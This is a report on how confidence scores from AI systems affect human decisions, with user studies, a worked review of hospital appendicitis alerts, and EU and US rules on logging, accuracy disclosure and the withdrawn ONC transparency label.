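In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people difficult yes-or-no medical questions, most of them with answers from a fictional AI search engine. When answers included first-person doubts such as "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with the AI less often and got more questions right. Impersonal doubts such as "It's not clear, but..." had similar but weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

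The researchers added the doubts at random, to right and wrong answers alike, so the wording did not show people which answers were wrong. The doubts seem to have made people more careful in general. That helps if the AI is often wrong and people can check elsewhere. If the AI were right 95% of the time, people would mostly be doubting right answers.

Small changes in wording can also greatly change how often people rely on an answer. In the trivia experiment in *Relying on the Unreliable*, people relied on 88% of answers that began "I'm sure it's", 68% of those that began "I'm fairly sure it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's", and only 4% of those that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's". If a chatbot says "I'm pretty sure" when it has an 80% chance of being right, many people will reject an answer they should probably accept.

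Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, compared words with numbers on a much larger scale. They showed each of 5,151 American adults one chatbot answer about gardening, physics or a blood pressure drug. Some answers had no indicator, some had sources, and others had a high or low confidence rating, given as a label, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a phrase.

People rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 on average and low-confidence answers at 3.62, on a scale from 1 to 5. That difference is less than 4% of the scale's range, and no format made it reliably larger. People were no better at recognising errors from the text. They also rated right answers at 3.77 on average and wrong ones at 3.62, although the wrong medical answer recommended a starting dose five times too high. The experiment measured opinions rather than decisions, and people who saw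 only one answer could not learn how reliable the scores were. It may therefore understate how much a score could help someone who uses a system regularly.

### Why people misuse or ignore scores

People may ignore a confidence score because they overestimate the accuracy of their own judgment. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people in a fact-checking experiment gave AI predictions too little weight, mainly for this reason. For example, a fact-checker who is right 70% of the time but believes the figure is 90% will overrule an AI that reports a well-calibrated 85%, and will be wrong more often as a result.

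Others read a high score as a guarantee. Before their experiment, Warren and colleagues interviewed eight people aged 16 to 29 about what a chatbot's confidence meant to them. Some thought it was the chance that the answer was right, and others the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again. Several people switched between meanings during the interview. A score of 85% can therefore lead some users to check the answer for errors and others to accept it unchecked.

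People may also let the AI's confidence replace their own judgment. Agarwal and colleagues found that people put in less effort when the AI was confident. This matters because a second opinion is most useful when it is independent of the first. If a doctor and an AI are each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, they are right 94% of the time when they agree. If the doctor adopts the AI's answer, they always agree but are right only 80% of the time. The hospital's records would then list every diagnosis as confirmed by a doctor, even though nobody had checked it.

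More detailed scores can make this problem worse. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, had 192 people answer eight difficult medical questions with the help of an AI that was wrong on four of them. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or highlighting on the words to which the model had given a low probability. None of these reliably improved accuracy, and each affected behaviour differently:

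| Display | Effect compared with no uncertainty information |
|---|---|
| One score for the answer | People were less confident in their own answers |
| A score for each step | People were less confident in their own answers and made fewer outside checks, such as web searches |
| Highlighted words | People agreed with the AI more often |

With step-by-step scores, people seem to have studied the AI's reported uncertainty instead of looking for outside evidence. The scores came from an older, smaller model, GPT-4o mini, and the researchers deliberately kept cases in which it was confident but wrong. They also calculated and displayed each kind of score differently, so the amount of detail may not explain all the differences.

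Finally, people may tire of warnings. If every answer carries a warning, users can't use the warnings to decide which answers to check, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out. Warning only about low scores helps if wrong answers tend to get lower scores than right ones. Even with the better of GPT-4o's two scores in the exam test described earlier, about two in three warnings would have been false alarms. The experiments in this section were too short to show how people respond after months of such warnings. In the longest, each participant made 60 decisions, including practice.

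### Better formats and training

One reply to these findings is that developers should design better displays instead of blaming users. An expert interviewed by Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) said that, in tools for doctors, "the burden should sit on the system to communicate uncertainty visibly". The article also describes BODHI, a framework intended to make medical models hedge more and ask for missing context.

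The experiments partly support this reply. Matching a model's wording to its confidence made people better at judging its answers, and a score for each case led to better decisions than a general statement of accuracy. But a better format cannot correct a wrong score. In the experiment by Behzad and colleagues, both formats that improved decisions also made people more likely to accept confident errors. A better format also cannot give people the knowledge they need to replace a doubtful answer.

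Users' stated preferences also don't reliably predict what will help them. Most of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred percentages because they seemed more exact, but in the experiment percentages did not make people respond more strongly to the difference between high and low confidence. In a separate survey of 1,000 American AI users, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health advice, but asking a chatbot for its confidence was one of the least common ways they checked an answer. Clearly explaining what the number means might reduce the confusion found in the interviews, but the experiment did not test the effect of an explanation separately.

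Training might help people learn how far to trust a particular system. *Beyond Confidence Scores* argues that they learn this through exposure rather than explanation, because participants made better decisions without reporting that they understood the AI better. The experiment does not establish this, because every group had the same practice and feedback. A test would have to give feedback to only some participants. Zhang and colleagues also gave participants 20 practice cases and feedback after every decision, and confidence scores still did not make decisions more accurate. Doctors and lawyers usually get much slower feedback. A doctor who sends a child home may never learn that another hospital treated the child for appendicitis.

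Most of these experiments used members of the public, often on questions they knew little about. Professionals may do better because they can draw on their own knowledge when a score is low, but expertise does not always protect them from bad advice. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) reports that wrong AI predictions tend to make experts in safety-critical work perform worse. Moehring, who worked on the fact-checking experiment, has also studied radiologists, and MIT IDE's *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (2025) describes the results of giving AI to both groups as disappointing. Neither finding directly tests confidence scores. A direct test would give professionals the same AI advice with and without a score and count both kinds of error.

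Asking professionals whether confidence scores help them would not be enough. AI Frontiers cites a study in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they were 20% faster. Doctors could be just as wrong about whether a confidence score improves their diagnoses.

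## Logs of AI-assisted decisions

Doctors may not notice whether a confidence score is improving their decisions, so a hospital needs records to find out. A useful decision log records the score, the doctor's decision, and the outcome for each case. Comparing scores with outcomes shows whether the system is calibrated on the hospital's own patients. Comparing scores with decisions shows how readily doctors follow the system at each confidence level, and comparing decisions with outcomes shows how often the doctors are right.

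The score may already be on the provider's server, the decision in the doctor's notes and the outcome in a surgeon's report. Unless something links these records to the same child at the same moment, nobody can calculate how often a score of 80% was right. The decision matters even for checking calibration, because it affects which outcomes the hospital learns. Surgery gives a definite diagnosis, but the hospital may never find out whether a child who went home and didn't come back had the condition.

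### What an entry needs to contain

The table shows what the log might hold for one child with abdominal pain.

| Field | Example | Use in a later review |
|---|---|---|
| Case and time | Patient code 4471, 14:05 | Links the entry to the outcome and shows what doctors already knew |
| Input, or a reference to it | Blood results and ultrasound report as they stood at 14:05 | Lets a reviewer run the case again |
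| Model version and settings | Version 3.2, prompt 7 | Separates results from before and after an update |
| Output | Acute appendicitis | Gives the reviewer an answer to mark right or wrong |
| Confidence and how the system obtained it | 0.80, from a raw score of 0.94 after temperature scaling | Shows whether the raw score or the correction is at fault |
| What the user saw | "Appendicitis, 80%", after examining the child | Shows whether the doctor could have used the score |
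| What the user did, and why | Ordered a second ultrasound because the abdomen was not tender | Shows when doctors overrule the system and whether they are right to |
| Outcome, with date and source | No appendicitis, from a phone call after 14 days | Allows the calibration check |

Price (2026), in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI*, points out that a language model's answers can change with the prompt and with any documents it uses, so a chatbot's log should identify those as well as the model's version. More conventional medical AI can also change after approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer submit a plan for future changes and then make them without a new application.

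The log has to record how the system obtained the score because a model's calibration can depend heavily on how it is prompted for its confidence, as it did with GPT-3.5. The log also has to record when the score arrived, because a score can look better than it is if doctors already suspect the disease by then, as happened with Epic's sepsis model.

Doctors in a hurry will probably not record the reason for their decision, so a short list of common reasons may work better than a blank text box. If doctors who reject alerts because "the abdomen is not tender" are nearly always right, the provider learns that the system gives too little weight to the physical examination.

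### Reviewing 500 alerts

Suppose the system raises an alert whenever it detects possible appendicitis, and the hospital reviews 500 logged alerts with a score of 0.8. It finds that 310 of the children, or 62%, had appendicitis. If the system were calibrated, the number would have been about 400. The margin of error for 500 cases is about 4 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 58% and 66%. The hospital can conclude that the system is overconfident at a score of 0.8 for patients like these.

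A 62% chance of appendicitis still justifies treatment at the earlier 10% threshold. But if the hospital lets surgeons skip a confirming scan only at 75% or more, these children should have had the scan. The review does not show how accurate the system is at other scores. It can show how many cases the system missed only if the hospital also logs and follows up children without an alert.

The average may also hide a change over time. Suppose the provider updated the model halfway through the year, and the alerts were right in 195 of 250 cases (78%) before the update and 115 of 250 (46%) after it. The old version was close to calibrated. Lowering every 0.8 to 0.62 would leave the current version overconfident, and this would not show in a log without the version field.

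A hospital can decide in advance what to do about such a result. In *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care*, Kelly (2026) proposes treating calibration as the developer's promise to the hospital. A statistically significant rise in calibration error above its level at deployment could count as a breach, and the hospital would then have to correct the problem or suspend the system. Kelly acknowledges that many of the metrics have no accepted threshold, so each hospital would have to set its own.

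### Missing outcomes

The hospital's conclusion is less certain if it doesn't know every outcome. Suppose the system raised 800 alerts at 0.8, but the hospital knows the outcomes of only the 500 in the review. If all of the other 300 children had appendicitis, the system was right in 610 of 800 cases, or 76%. If none did, it was right in 39%. Both figures are below 80%, so the alerts were still overconfident, but the hospital no longer knows by how much. If 450 or more outcomes were missing, it could not rule out an accuracy of 80%.

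Outcomes also tend to go missing for reasons related to the diagnosis. If doctors send home the children who look well, the hospital will hear least about those who are least likely to be ill. If 20% of the 300 children with missing outcomes had appendicitis, the system was right in 370 of 800 cases, or 46%, and the hospital's figure of 62% is too high. But if the hospital transfers its clearest cases to a specialist centre and never hears back, perhaps 90% of those 300 had appendicitis. The system would then have been right in 580 cases, or 73%, and the 500 known outcomes are consistent with both this figure and 46%.

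The hospital could solve this by following up a random sample of the missing cases, but not by collecting more records of the same kind. For example, it could call 60 of the 300 families. If 12 said that another doctor had diagnosed appendicitis, the hospital would estimate that 60 of the 300 children had it, which gives the 46%.

Treatment can also obscure the outcome. A doctor who acts on an alert may cure a mild case with antibiotics before anyone confirms it, and the hospital will then log the alert as wrong. If that happened to 60 of the 190 children whose alerts the hospital counted as wrong, the system was right in 74% of the 500 cases. The hospital may also count a wrong alert as right if the recorded outcome is only a final diagnosis that the doctor copied from the system. A laboratory report on the removed appendix is better evidence because it does not depend on the alert.

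### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires logs for systems that it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's text of *Article 12* says that these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The system must be able to record events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or changes that amount to a substantial modification
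- helping the provider monitor the system after sale
- helping the deployer monitor its operation

The article has more specific requirements for remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition in a public place. Logs from these systems must contain at least the start and end of each use, the database that the system searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who checked the result. The list does not include the strength of the match. According to an annotated edition of *Article 12*, these duties apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

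Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs that are under their control. In the Commission's text, *Article 26*(6) places the same duty on deployers. Both must keep the logs for as long as suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep them with the records that financial law already requires.

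None of the three articles mentions a confidence score or the eventual outcome. *Record keeping*, a guide to the Act, notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. A regulator could argue that nobody can monitor a diagnostic system without its scores, but a provider could answer that error messages and usage data are enough. The duty to keep logs covers only what the system generates automatically, so a hospital could comply without adding the patient's eventual diagnosis. If the provider runs the system on its own servers, it may control the scores while the hospital controls the outcomes, so neither could check calibration alone.

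Keeping logs for six months leaves ample time to check a diagnosis of appendicitis. But a tumour that a system missed on a scan might not be found for years, and by then the hospital might have deleted the system's confidence score.

Compliance checks may not show whether a system's confidence scores are calibrated in use. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) includes two relevant checks in its list of ways to verify that a system meets the law. One, classified as a check on the organisation's processes, confirms that tamper-evident logs record the system's actions and decisions. The other, classified as a test of the model, compares its confidence scores with its performance. A hospital could satisfy both with a good log and a good test from before purchase, and still not know whether the scores are calibrated on its current patients.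 Records of human decisions may be missing too. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that organisations often point to an organisational chart as proof of human oversight, when they need a named reviewer, a rule for when to intervene and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

### The ISO/IEC 24970 standard

Technical standards could fill in what the Act leaves open. The main international standard on this subject, ISO/IEC 24970, was still unpublished in June 2026. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported that it had just reached the final draft, the last stage before publication. A companion European standard, which links the international one to Article 12, had reached the enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment on a draft. Catalogue entries give May and June 2027 as the publication dates for the European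 texts. Once the EU formally recognises such a standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

The draft international standard, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), would allow logs to include inputs, outputs, decisions, user notes and cases in which a user overrides the system, but its list does not make any of these mandatory. Unusual inputs, signs of drift and human interventions can trigger an entry, and the provider would have to explain and justify which events it logs. A summary by the German engineering association VDE describes the required information as details of errors, how the system handled them, time stamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user IDs. A log with only those fields could not support the review of 500 alerts.

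CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the European companion draft from May 2026, lists changes in prediction accuracy among the events that a system can log. Detecting such a change requires someone to supply the actual outcomes. The draft also defines traceability as the ability to verify from the logs that a system worked like the version on the market and within its intended purpose. A system that was overconfident when sold and has not changed since would pass that test. The draft goes beyond the Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs. Where harm is irreversible, the logs must cover the period until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause.

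### Why errors go unnoticed and unshared

American hospitals already report some failures of medical AI to MAUDE, the FDA's database for all medical devices, but Price argues that it misses most of what matters. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause them. Hospitals don't have to report malfunctions, and individual doctors and patients don't have to report anything. Manufacturers submit almost 97% of reports.

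Even a complete database of this kind would not reveal miscalibration, because each report describes one recognised failure. The 190 wrong alerts in the example might have led to no injury that anyone would connect to the system. The miscalibration becomes visible only when someone counts them alongside the 310 correct alerts. Poor performance on one group of patients is equally hard to detect from single incidents.

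The reports that are filed often contain little detail. Price cites a study by Babic and colleagues of all reports about AI devices from 2010 to 2023. Five devices accounted for 98% of the reports, and most descriptions contained only the word "malfunction". Across all devices, manufacturers filed almost a third of reports late, usually by more than six months. Six months is a long delay for AI devices, because 43% of their recalls come within a year of clearance. Another study found that problems with how people used an AI device were four times as likely to harm patients as technical faults, although technical faults made up most of the reports. This supports logging what the user saw and did. These figures don't measure how many errors go unreported.

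Price attributes much of the lack of sharing to money. Insurers rarely pay for continuous monitoring, so poorer hospitals can't afford it. Richer hospitals gain little from sharing what they find. Price proposes that the FDA require developers to share as a condition of approval, and that Medicare and Medicaid, the large public insurance programmes, require hospitals to share as a condition of payment.

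Price also wants hospitals to share successes. If one hospital's alerts scored 0.8 are right 80% of the time because its nurses repeat doubtful blood tests first, other hospitals could copy the practice, but a database of failures would not record it. Epic already pools patient records through its Cosmos product, but only customers who contribute their data can use it. Reporting what works is harder to automate than reporting accuracy, and Price concedes that changes in how staff work may still need written accounts and grants to pay for them.

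### Privacy, cost, secrecy and lawsuits

A full log contains sensitive information about patients and a detailed record of each doctor's judgments. The hospital can reduce the privacy risk by storing a reference to the medical record instead of a copy, provided that it can recover the record as it stood at the time. The calibration check needs only the score, the version, the outcome and perhaps the patient's age group. If the hospital removed every identifier immediately, however, nobody could add a diagnosis that arrives two weeks later. A code in the log, with its key stored separately, lets staff match the outcome to the right entry once it is known. The draft of ISO/IEC 24970 permits limits on log content and retention to protect privacy, but the provider has to justify them.

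Logging also costs money and can slow a system down, according to the same draft. Storing text is a minor expense, since a thousand 2-kilobyte entries a day take up less than a gigabyte a year. Scans are far larger, which is another reason to store references to them. Finding out what happened to the patients costs more than storage. If a clinician needs ten minutes to establish each outcome, 500 alerts take 83 hours. A hospital can reduce that time by reviewing a random sample, though a smaller sample will miss smaller errors.

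Providers may regard performance data as a trade secret. A calibration check does not require the model's parameters or training data, so a provider can keep those private. Price calls it "deeply unhelpful" to treat data on how AI performs in different hospitals as property. Price also argues that rules for future data, tied to approval or funding, would avoid the legal objections to seizing existing secrets. Another objection is that hospitals will put less effort into improving their use of AI if they must give the results away. Price doubts this, because hospitals mainly want to solve their own problems and such improvements are fairly cheap, but calls this an intuition.

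Finally, a log could become evidence in a malpractice case. A patient's lawyer could use it to show that the doctor overruled a score of 95% and was wrong. Doctors might start following the system to protect themselves, and a hospital might prefer not to review its alerts, because once it finds that they are 62% accurate, it can no longer say it was unaware of the problem.

But the log can also help the defence. A doctor who overruled an alert with a stated confidence of 80% could use the log to show that such alerts were right only 62% of the time. Without a log, the court would have to rely on the doctor's memory, which hindsight can distort. Lawmakers can also protect safety reviews while leaving the patient's own record open to the court. A 2005 American law does this for some of the analyses that hospitals send to patient safety organisations. In the EU, hospitals will not be able to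 avoid the evidence lawfully once Article 26 applies, because Article 26(5) requires them to monitor high-risk systems and to tell the provider and the authorities if they have reason to think a system presents a risk.

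## What laws and regulators now require

None of the main AI rules in the European Union or the United States requires a system to show its confidence in a particular output. Several require providers to disclose average performance figures, but they mostly let providers choose which figures, so providers can leave out calibration. The table shows the rules as of December 5, 2026.

| Rule | Confidence in each case | Average performance | Status |
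|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Not required | Required | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU medical device law | Not required | Required for diagnostic devices | In force |
| EU data protection law | Not required | Not required | In force |
| US rule on health-record software (HTI-1) | Not required | Required, with gaps allowed | In force until December 28, 2026 |
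| US medical device rules | Not required | Required for many AI devices | In force, with much of the detail in non-binding guidance |

### Which systems the AI Act covers

The AI Act's duties on accuracy, human oversight, and logging apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III lists some of these, including systems that officials use to decide who gets public benefits, that courts use to research the law, and that emergency services use to triage patients. The rest are AI systems in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as most diagnostic software sold as a medical device.

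The Act originally applied these duties to the Annex III systems from August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from August 2027. An amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, moved the dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2028. The provider of the appendicitis system therefore has until August 2028 to comply.

Many uses of AI in law will stay outside these duties even then. Annex III covers tools for judges and others who resolve disputes, but not a law firm's AI research tool. The provider of a general chatbot has to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, but doesn't have to tell them how likely its answers are to be wrong.

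### Accuracy figures in the instructions for use

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout its life. The provider has to declare the accuracy of the system as a whole, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. The Act sets no minimum accuracy and doesn't name any metrics. It leaves those details to benchmarks and measurement methods that the European Commission is supposed to encourage others to develop.

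The choice of metric matters because a hospital that sees only accuracy figures could buy a system that misses every case of a disease. Suppose a provider tests two systems on 1,000 children with abdominal pain, of whom 100 have appendicitis. The first system never diagnoses appendicitis, so it is right about 900 children and has an accuracy of 90%. The second finds 90 of the 100 cases but raises 110 false alarms, so it is right about 880 children and has an accuracy of 88%.

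A regulator could object that plain accuracy is not a relevant metric for such a system. The Act gives this objection some support, because Annex IV requires the provider's technical documentation to explain why the chosen metrics are appropriate. But the provider keeps that documentation for the authorities, and a hospital has no general right to see it.

Article 13 also requires the provider to describe, in the instructions, foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy. These should include some kinds of distribution shift, such as using a system tested on teenagers to diagnose toddlers. The provider must also report performance for specific groups of people "when appropriate" and give deployers the information they need to interpret the system's output "where applicable".

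The last item provides the best legal argument that the Act requires calibration results. If a screen shows "appendicitis, 90%", a doctor cannot interpret the number without knowing whether about nine in ten such diagnoses are right. A provider could respond that its instructions describe the number as only a relative score. That might satisfy Article 13, but the doctor would still lack a probability to compare with a treatment threshold. The argument also applies only to systems that display a score. A provider whose system displays just "appendicitis" has less to explain, so the Act may give cautious providers a reason to leave the number out.

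### Human oversight

Article 14 comes closer to addressing individual cases. Providers must deliver high-risk systems in a form that lets the people overseeing them interpret the output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and decide to disregard it in a particular case. A doctor could use a calibrated confidence score for all three. But the Act requires such measures only "as appropriate and proportionate", and it gives interpretation tools as an example without mentioning confidence. A provider could try to comply by supplying a training course, a warning about overreliance and a display of the findings that led to the diagnosis.

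The Act guarantees doctors something like the AI's overall accuracy but leaves the confidence score for each case up to the provider. The experiments on human decisions suggest that this could be a weak point. In the study by Behzad and colleagues, a score for each case helped people more than a statement of overall accuracy. Average figures are more useful to the committee that chooses a system, since it isn't deciding about an individual patient.

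The Act does have one strict rule for individual outputs, which applies whether the system's confidence is high or low. If a remote biometric system identifies someone, for example by matching a face in a crowd to a database, the deployer may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities where this requirement is considered disproportionate.

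People affected by a decision get less information than deployers. Article 86 gives them a right to an explanation when a deployer bases certain important decisions on the output of an Annex III system. The explanation must cover the main elements of the decision and the system's role in it. A person refused a benefit could learn that a system had flagged their application as probably fraudulent without learning how often such flags are wrong.

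### EU law already in force

Until the AI Act's duties apply, hospitals in the EU can rely on the 2017 Medical Device Regulation, which requires diagnostic devices to be accurate enough for their intended purpose and manufacturers to state the limits of that accuracy. This suits a thermometer, because "accurate to within 0.1 °C" describes every reading. The equivalent for a diagnostic AI is less clear. An overall error rate of 10% is a limit of a kind, but it could combine 2% on easy cases with 40% on hard ones.

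Data protection law applies to many automated decisions about people, and in the EU it can also apply to calculating the probabilities behind them. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. The court held that calculating such a probability is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it to grant or refuse credit. A provider therefore cannot always avoid responsibility by describing its score as advice.

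People subject to such a decision have a right to meaningful information about the logic behind it. In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court held that this means the company must explain clearly how it used the person's data, and that a mathematical formula would not be enough. But neither ruling requires a company to disclose whether its probabilities are calibrated. An applicant with a stated 20% risk of default could find out which debts raised the figure, but not whether one in five people with that score default.

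### The American "nutrition label" for predictive tools

The most detailed disclosure duty in force in the United States ends on December 28, 2026. It comes from HTI-1, a 2024 rule by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the federal health department. ONC runs a voluntary certification programme for health-record software, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. According to the California Department of Justice (2026), almost every non-federal acute care hospital and about three in four office-based doctors use certified software.

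Since January 2025, HTI-1 has required certified software with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, to give users access to 31 "source attributes". According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these cover who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and population, its known risks and training data, how the developer validated it, how well it performs, and how the developer will maintain and monitor it. Developers also had to manage the risks of the tools they supplied.

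These disclosures describe the system as a whole. The performance entries cover the tool's validity and fairness in data from the same source as its training data, in outside data and in local data. HTI-1 doesn't prescribe a metric, so a developer could report AUROC, which measures ranking, and leave out calibration. The developer could also mark the results for outside and local data as unavailable.

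Such a label would have only partly protected hospitals from Epic's original sepsis model, because it could have shown Epic's own test results, which were much better than those researchers later found at the University of Michigan. But if the entry for outside data had read "not available", a hospital committee would have known to test the model on its own patients before relying on it.

A label can also contain accurate figures about the wrong outcome. The California Department of Justice cites the algorithm described earlier, which chose patients for extra care by predicting their costs and so underestimated the needs of Black patients. Its cost predictions could have been well calibrated for every group. The useful entry on a label would have been the description of the output, because an attentive reader could have seen from it that the algorithm did not measure illness.

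The California letter also describes a model in San Francisco that predicted which patients would miss appointments, so that clinics could double-book their slots. Clinics double-booked poor and marginalized patients more often. Better calibration would not necessarily have prevented this, because these patients may have missed more appointments, for example for lack of transport. A clinic cannot determine from performance figures whether double-booking is a fair response to a prediction.

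### Why ONC removed the label

ONC finalized the HTI-5 rule on October 26, 2026. Most of it takes effect on December 28, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a procedural review by the US Congress's audit office. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that the rule removes the decision support criterion's requirements for developers to display source attributes, manage the risks of their predictive tools under the programme, and keep the information about both up to date.

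ONC softened other parts of the rule after consulting the public. By the California Department of Justice's count, the proposal would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the final rule removes 14 and revises seven. ONC still went ahead with removing the label, although Nonalgorithmic writes that a large majority of comments on the removal opposed it.

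The proposal (Federal Register, 2025) gives several reasons, one of them political. President Trump had revoked an earlier executive order on safe and trustworthy AI, and a new order told agencies to review actions taken under it. ONC acknowledged that it had proposed the label more than six months before the revoked order was issued, but noted that the two had similar aims. The California Department of Justice replied, citing court rulings, that an executive order does not excuse an agency from justifying its decision.

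ONC also argued that nobody used the label. Developers had told it that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use it. ONC said it had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed a source attribute, or that the label had led a hospital to test or drop an algorithm.

This evidence is weak. When ONC published the proposal in December 2025, the label had been available for less than a year. Reading a label does not normally leave a public record, so there would be little public evidence even if hospital committees read labels regularly. The claim about clinicians comes from a letter by the EHR Association, which represents the companies that had to produce the labels. Those companies know their customers, but they had an interest in ending the requirement.

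Some commenters argued that ONC had the wrong readers in mind, according to Nonalgorithmic. A doctor may never open a label, but the staff who buy AI tools and check their safety could use it to compare a vendor's promises with its tool's results. ONC had partly anticipated this argument, since its complaint about the lack of evidence covers administrators as well as hospitals' decisions about which tools to adopt, but it offered no survey of the people who make those decisions.

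The evidence on the other side is also limited. The California Department of Justice had been asking hospitals about their algorithms since 2022. Many hospitals said they relied on vendors' assurances that their tools were fair, and they generally had little insight into how the tools worked. The letter also cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important. These findings show that hospitals want information, but not that the federal label changed their decisions or helped patients. The coalition has also introduced its own model cards in 36 health systems. Opponents of the repeal can cite this as evidence of demand, but ONC could use it to argue that hospitals can get labels without a mandate.

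### Costs, competitors and innovation

When ONC introduced the label, it predicted that hospitals would use the information to choose more accurate tools, and estimated savings of up to $3 billion over ten years for sepsis alone. When ONC proposed removing the label, it said it had found no published research showing that the label had improved hospitals' choices, and concluded that the benefits were not materializing. It presented no evidence that the benefits had failed to appear, and a year is a short time for a hospital to replace its sepsis model and publish the results.

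The health department now expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion. Pennic reports that this is the present value of saving $108.1 million a year forever, with a discount rate of 7%:

$108.1 million / 0.07 ≈ $1.54 billion

This figure covers the whole rule, including criteria unrelated to AI, so it does not show what the label cost. It also cannot be compared with the $3 billion, which was an upper estimate for one disease over ten years.

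Another of ONC's reasons was that developers of certified software had to disclose information that other companies selling similar AI tools did not. ONC said it lacked the legal power to cover everyone. Extending the duty to competitors would also remove this disadvantage to the developers, but would probably require Congress or another agency to act. The California Department of Justice called ONC's approach a "lowest common denominator" theory, and argued that standards for certified software influence the rest of the industry because so many hospitals use it.

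ONC and California also disagree about innovation. ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), argues that lower barriers to certification will bring in more competitors and give hospitals more choice. California argues in its letter that sharing test results would speed up development, and that hospitals adopt tools more readily when they trust them. More choice helps a hospital only if it can tell the products apart, which is harder without comparable figures. But HTI-1 did not guarantee comparable figures either, because it let developers choose their own metrics. California suggested revising the label to make it more useful, which would have addressed this problem but created more work for developers.

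The EHR Association (2026) welcomed the final rule in general terms and said its members were still evaluating it. Its statement does not mention the label.

### What remains for American hospitals

ONC defended the final rule by saying that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule, according to Nonalgorithmic. But many tools in health-record software fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices. The nondiscrimination rule, under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find out whether their decision tools use inputs such as race, sex or age. It does not require developers to help them, and the California Department of Justice expects compliance to become harder without the label. The nondiscrimination rule also has little bearing on calibration in general,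 because a tool that reports 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time for every group is dangerously overconfident without discriminating against anyone.

Hospitals can still ask for the information in their contracts. Nonalgorithmic recommends requiring the 31 attributes at purchase and with every update. A hospital that does so should also ask for the items the federal label lacked, especially a calibration plot and the number of cases it is based on. Large hospital chains are likely to get better terms than small rural hospitals, which also have fewer staff to check the figures.

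Consumer protection cases can punish a company for publishing misleading accuracy figures, but they do not oblige it to publish any. The California letter mentions a 2024 settlement in Texas with Pieces Technologies, which sells AI software that summarizes patients' records. The company had advertised a severe hallucination rate of less than 1 in 100,000, and the Texas attorney general alleged that such figures were probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed to explain how it defines and calculates any such figures it uses in marketing.

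The government can also obtain performance data as a customer. Nonalgorithmic describes records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. They come from WISeR, a Medicare pilot in six states in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and review by clinicians raised the figure to 84%. The clinicians therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not.

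Nonalgorithmic treats these 22 as reversals of the AI's decisions. But the system could have been working as intended if the AI approved clear cases and passed doubtful ones to people. The approval rates alone don't show which interpretation is right. If the AI had recorded a probability for each request, an auditor could check whether it had rated those 22 as likely to fail or as uncertain.

### When the FDA treats decision support as a device

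The FDA's rules depend first on whether software counts as a medical device. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts some software that supports doctors' decisions. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must let doctors review the basis of its recommendations so that they don't have to rely mainly on it.

In 2022 the FDA published guidance on this exemption that treated software as a device if it gave a risk score or probability for a specific disease. The rationale was that a doctor may accept a precise-looking number without checking it. But the guidance also gave developers who wanted to avoid device regulation a reason to list possible diagnoses without telling doctors how likely each one was.

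The FDA made the guidance more permissive in January 2026. For example, the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions for exemption. Doctors may no longer see alternatives next to a recommendation, so it is more important that they can review its basis.

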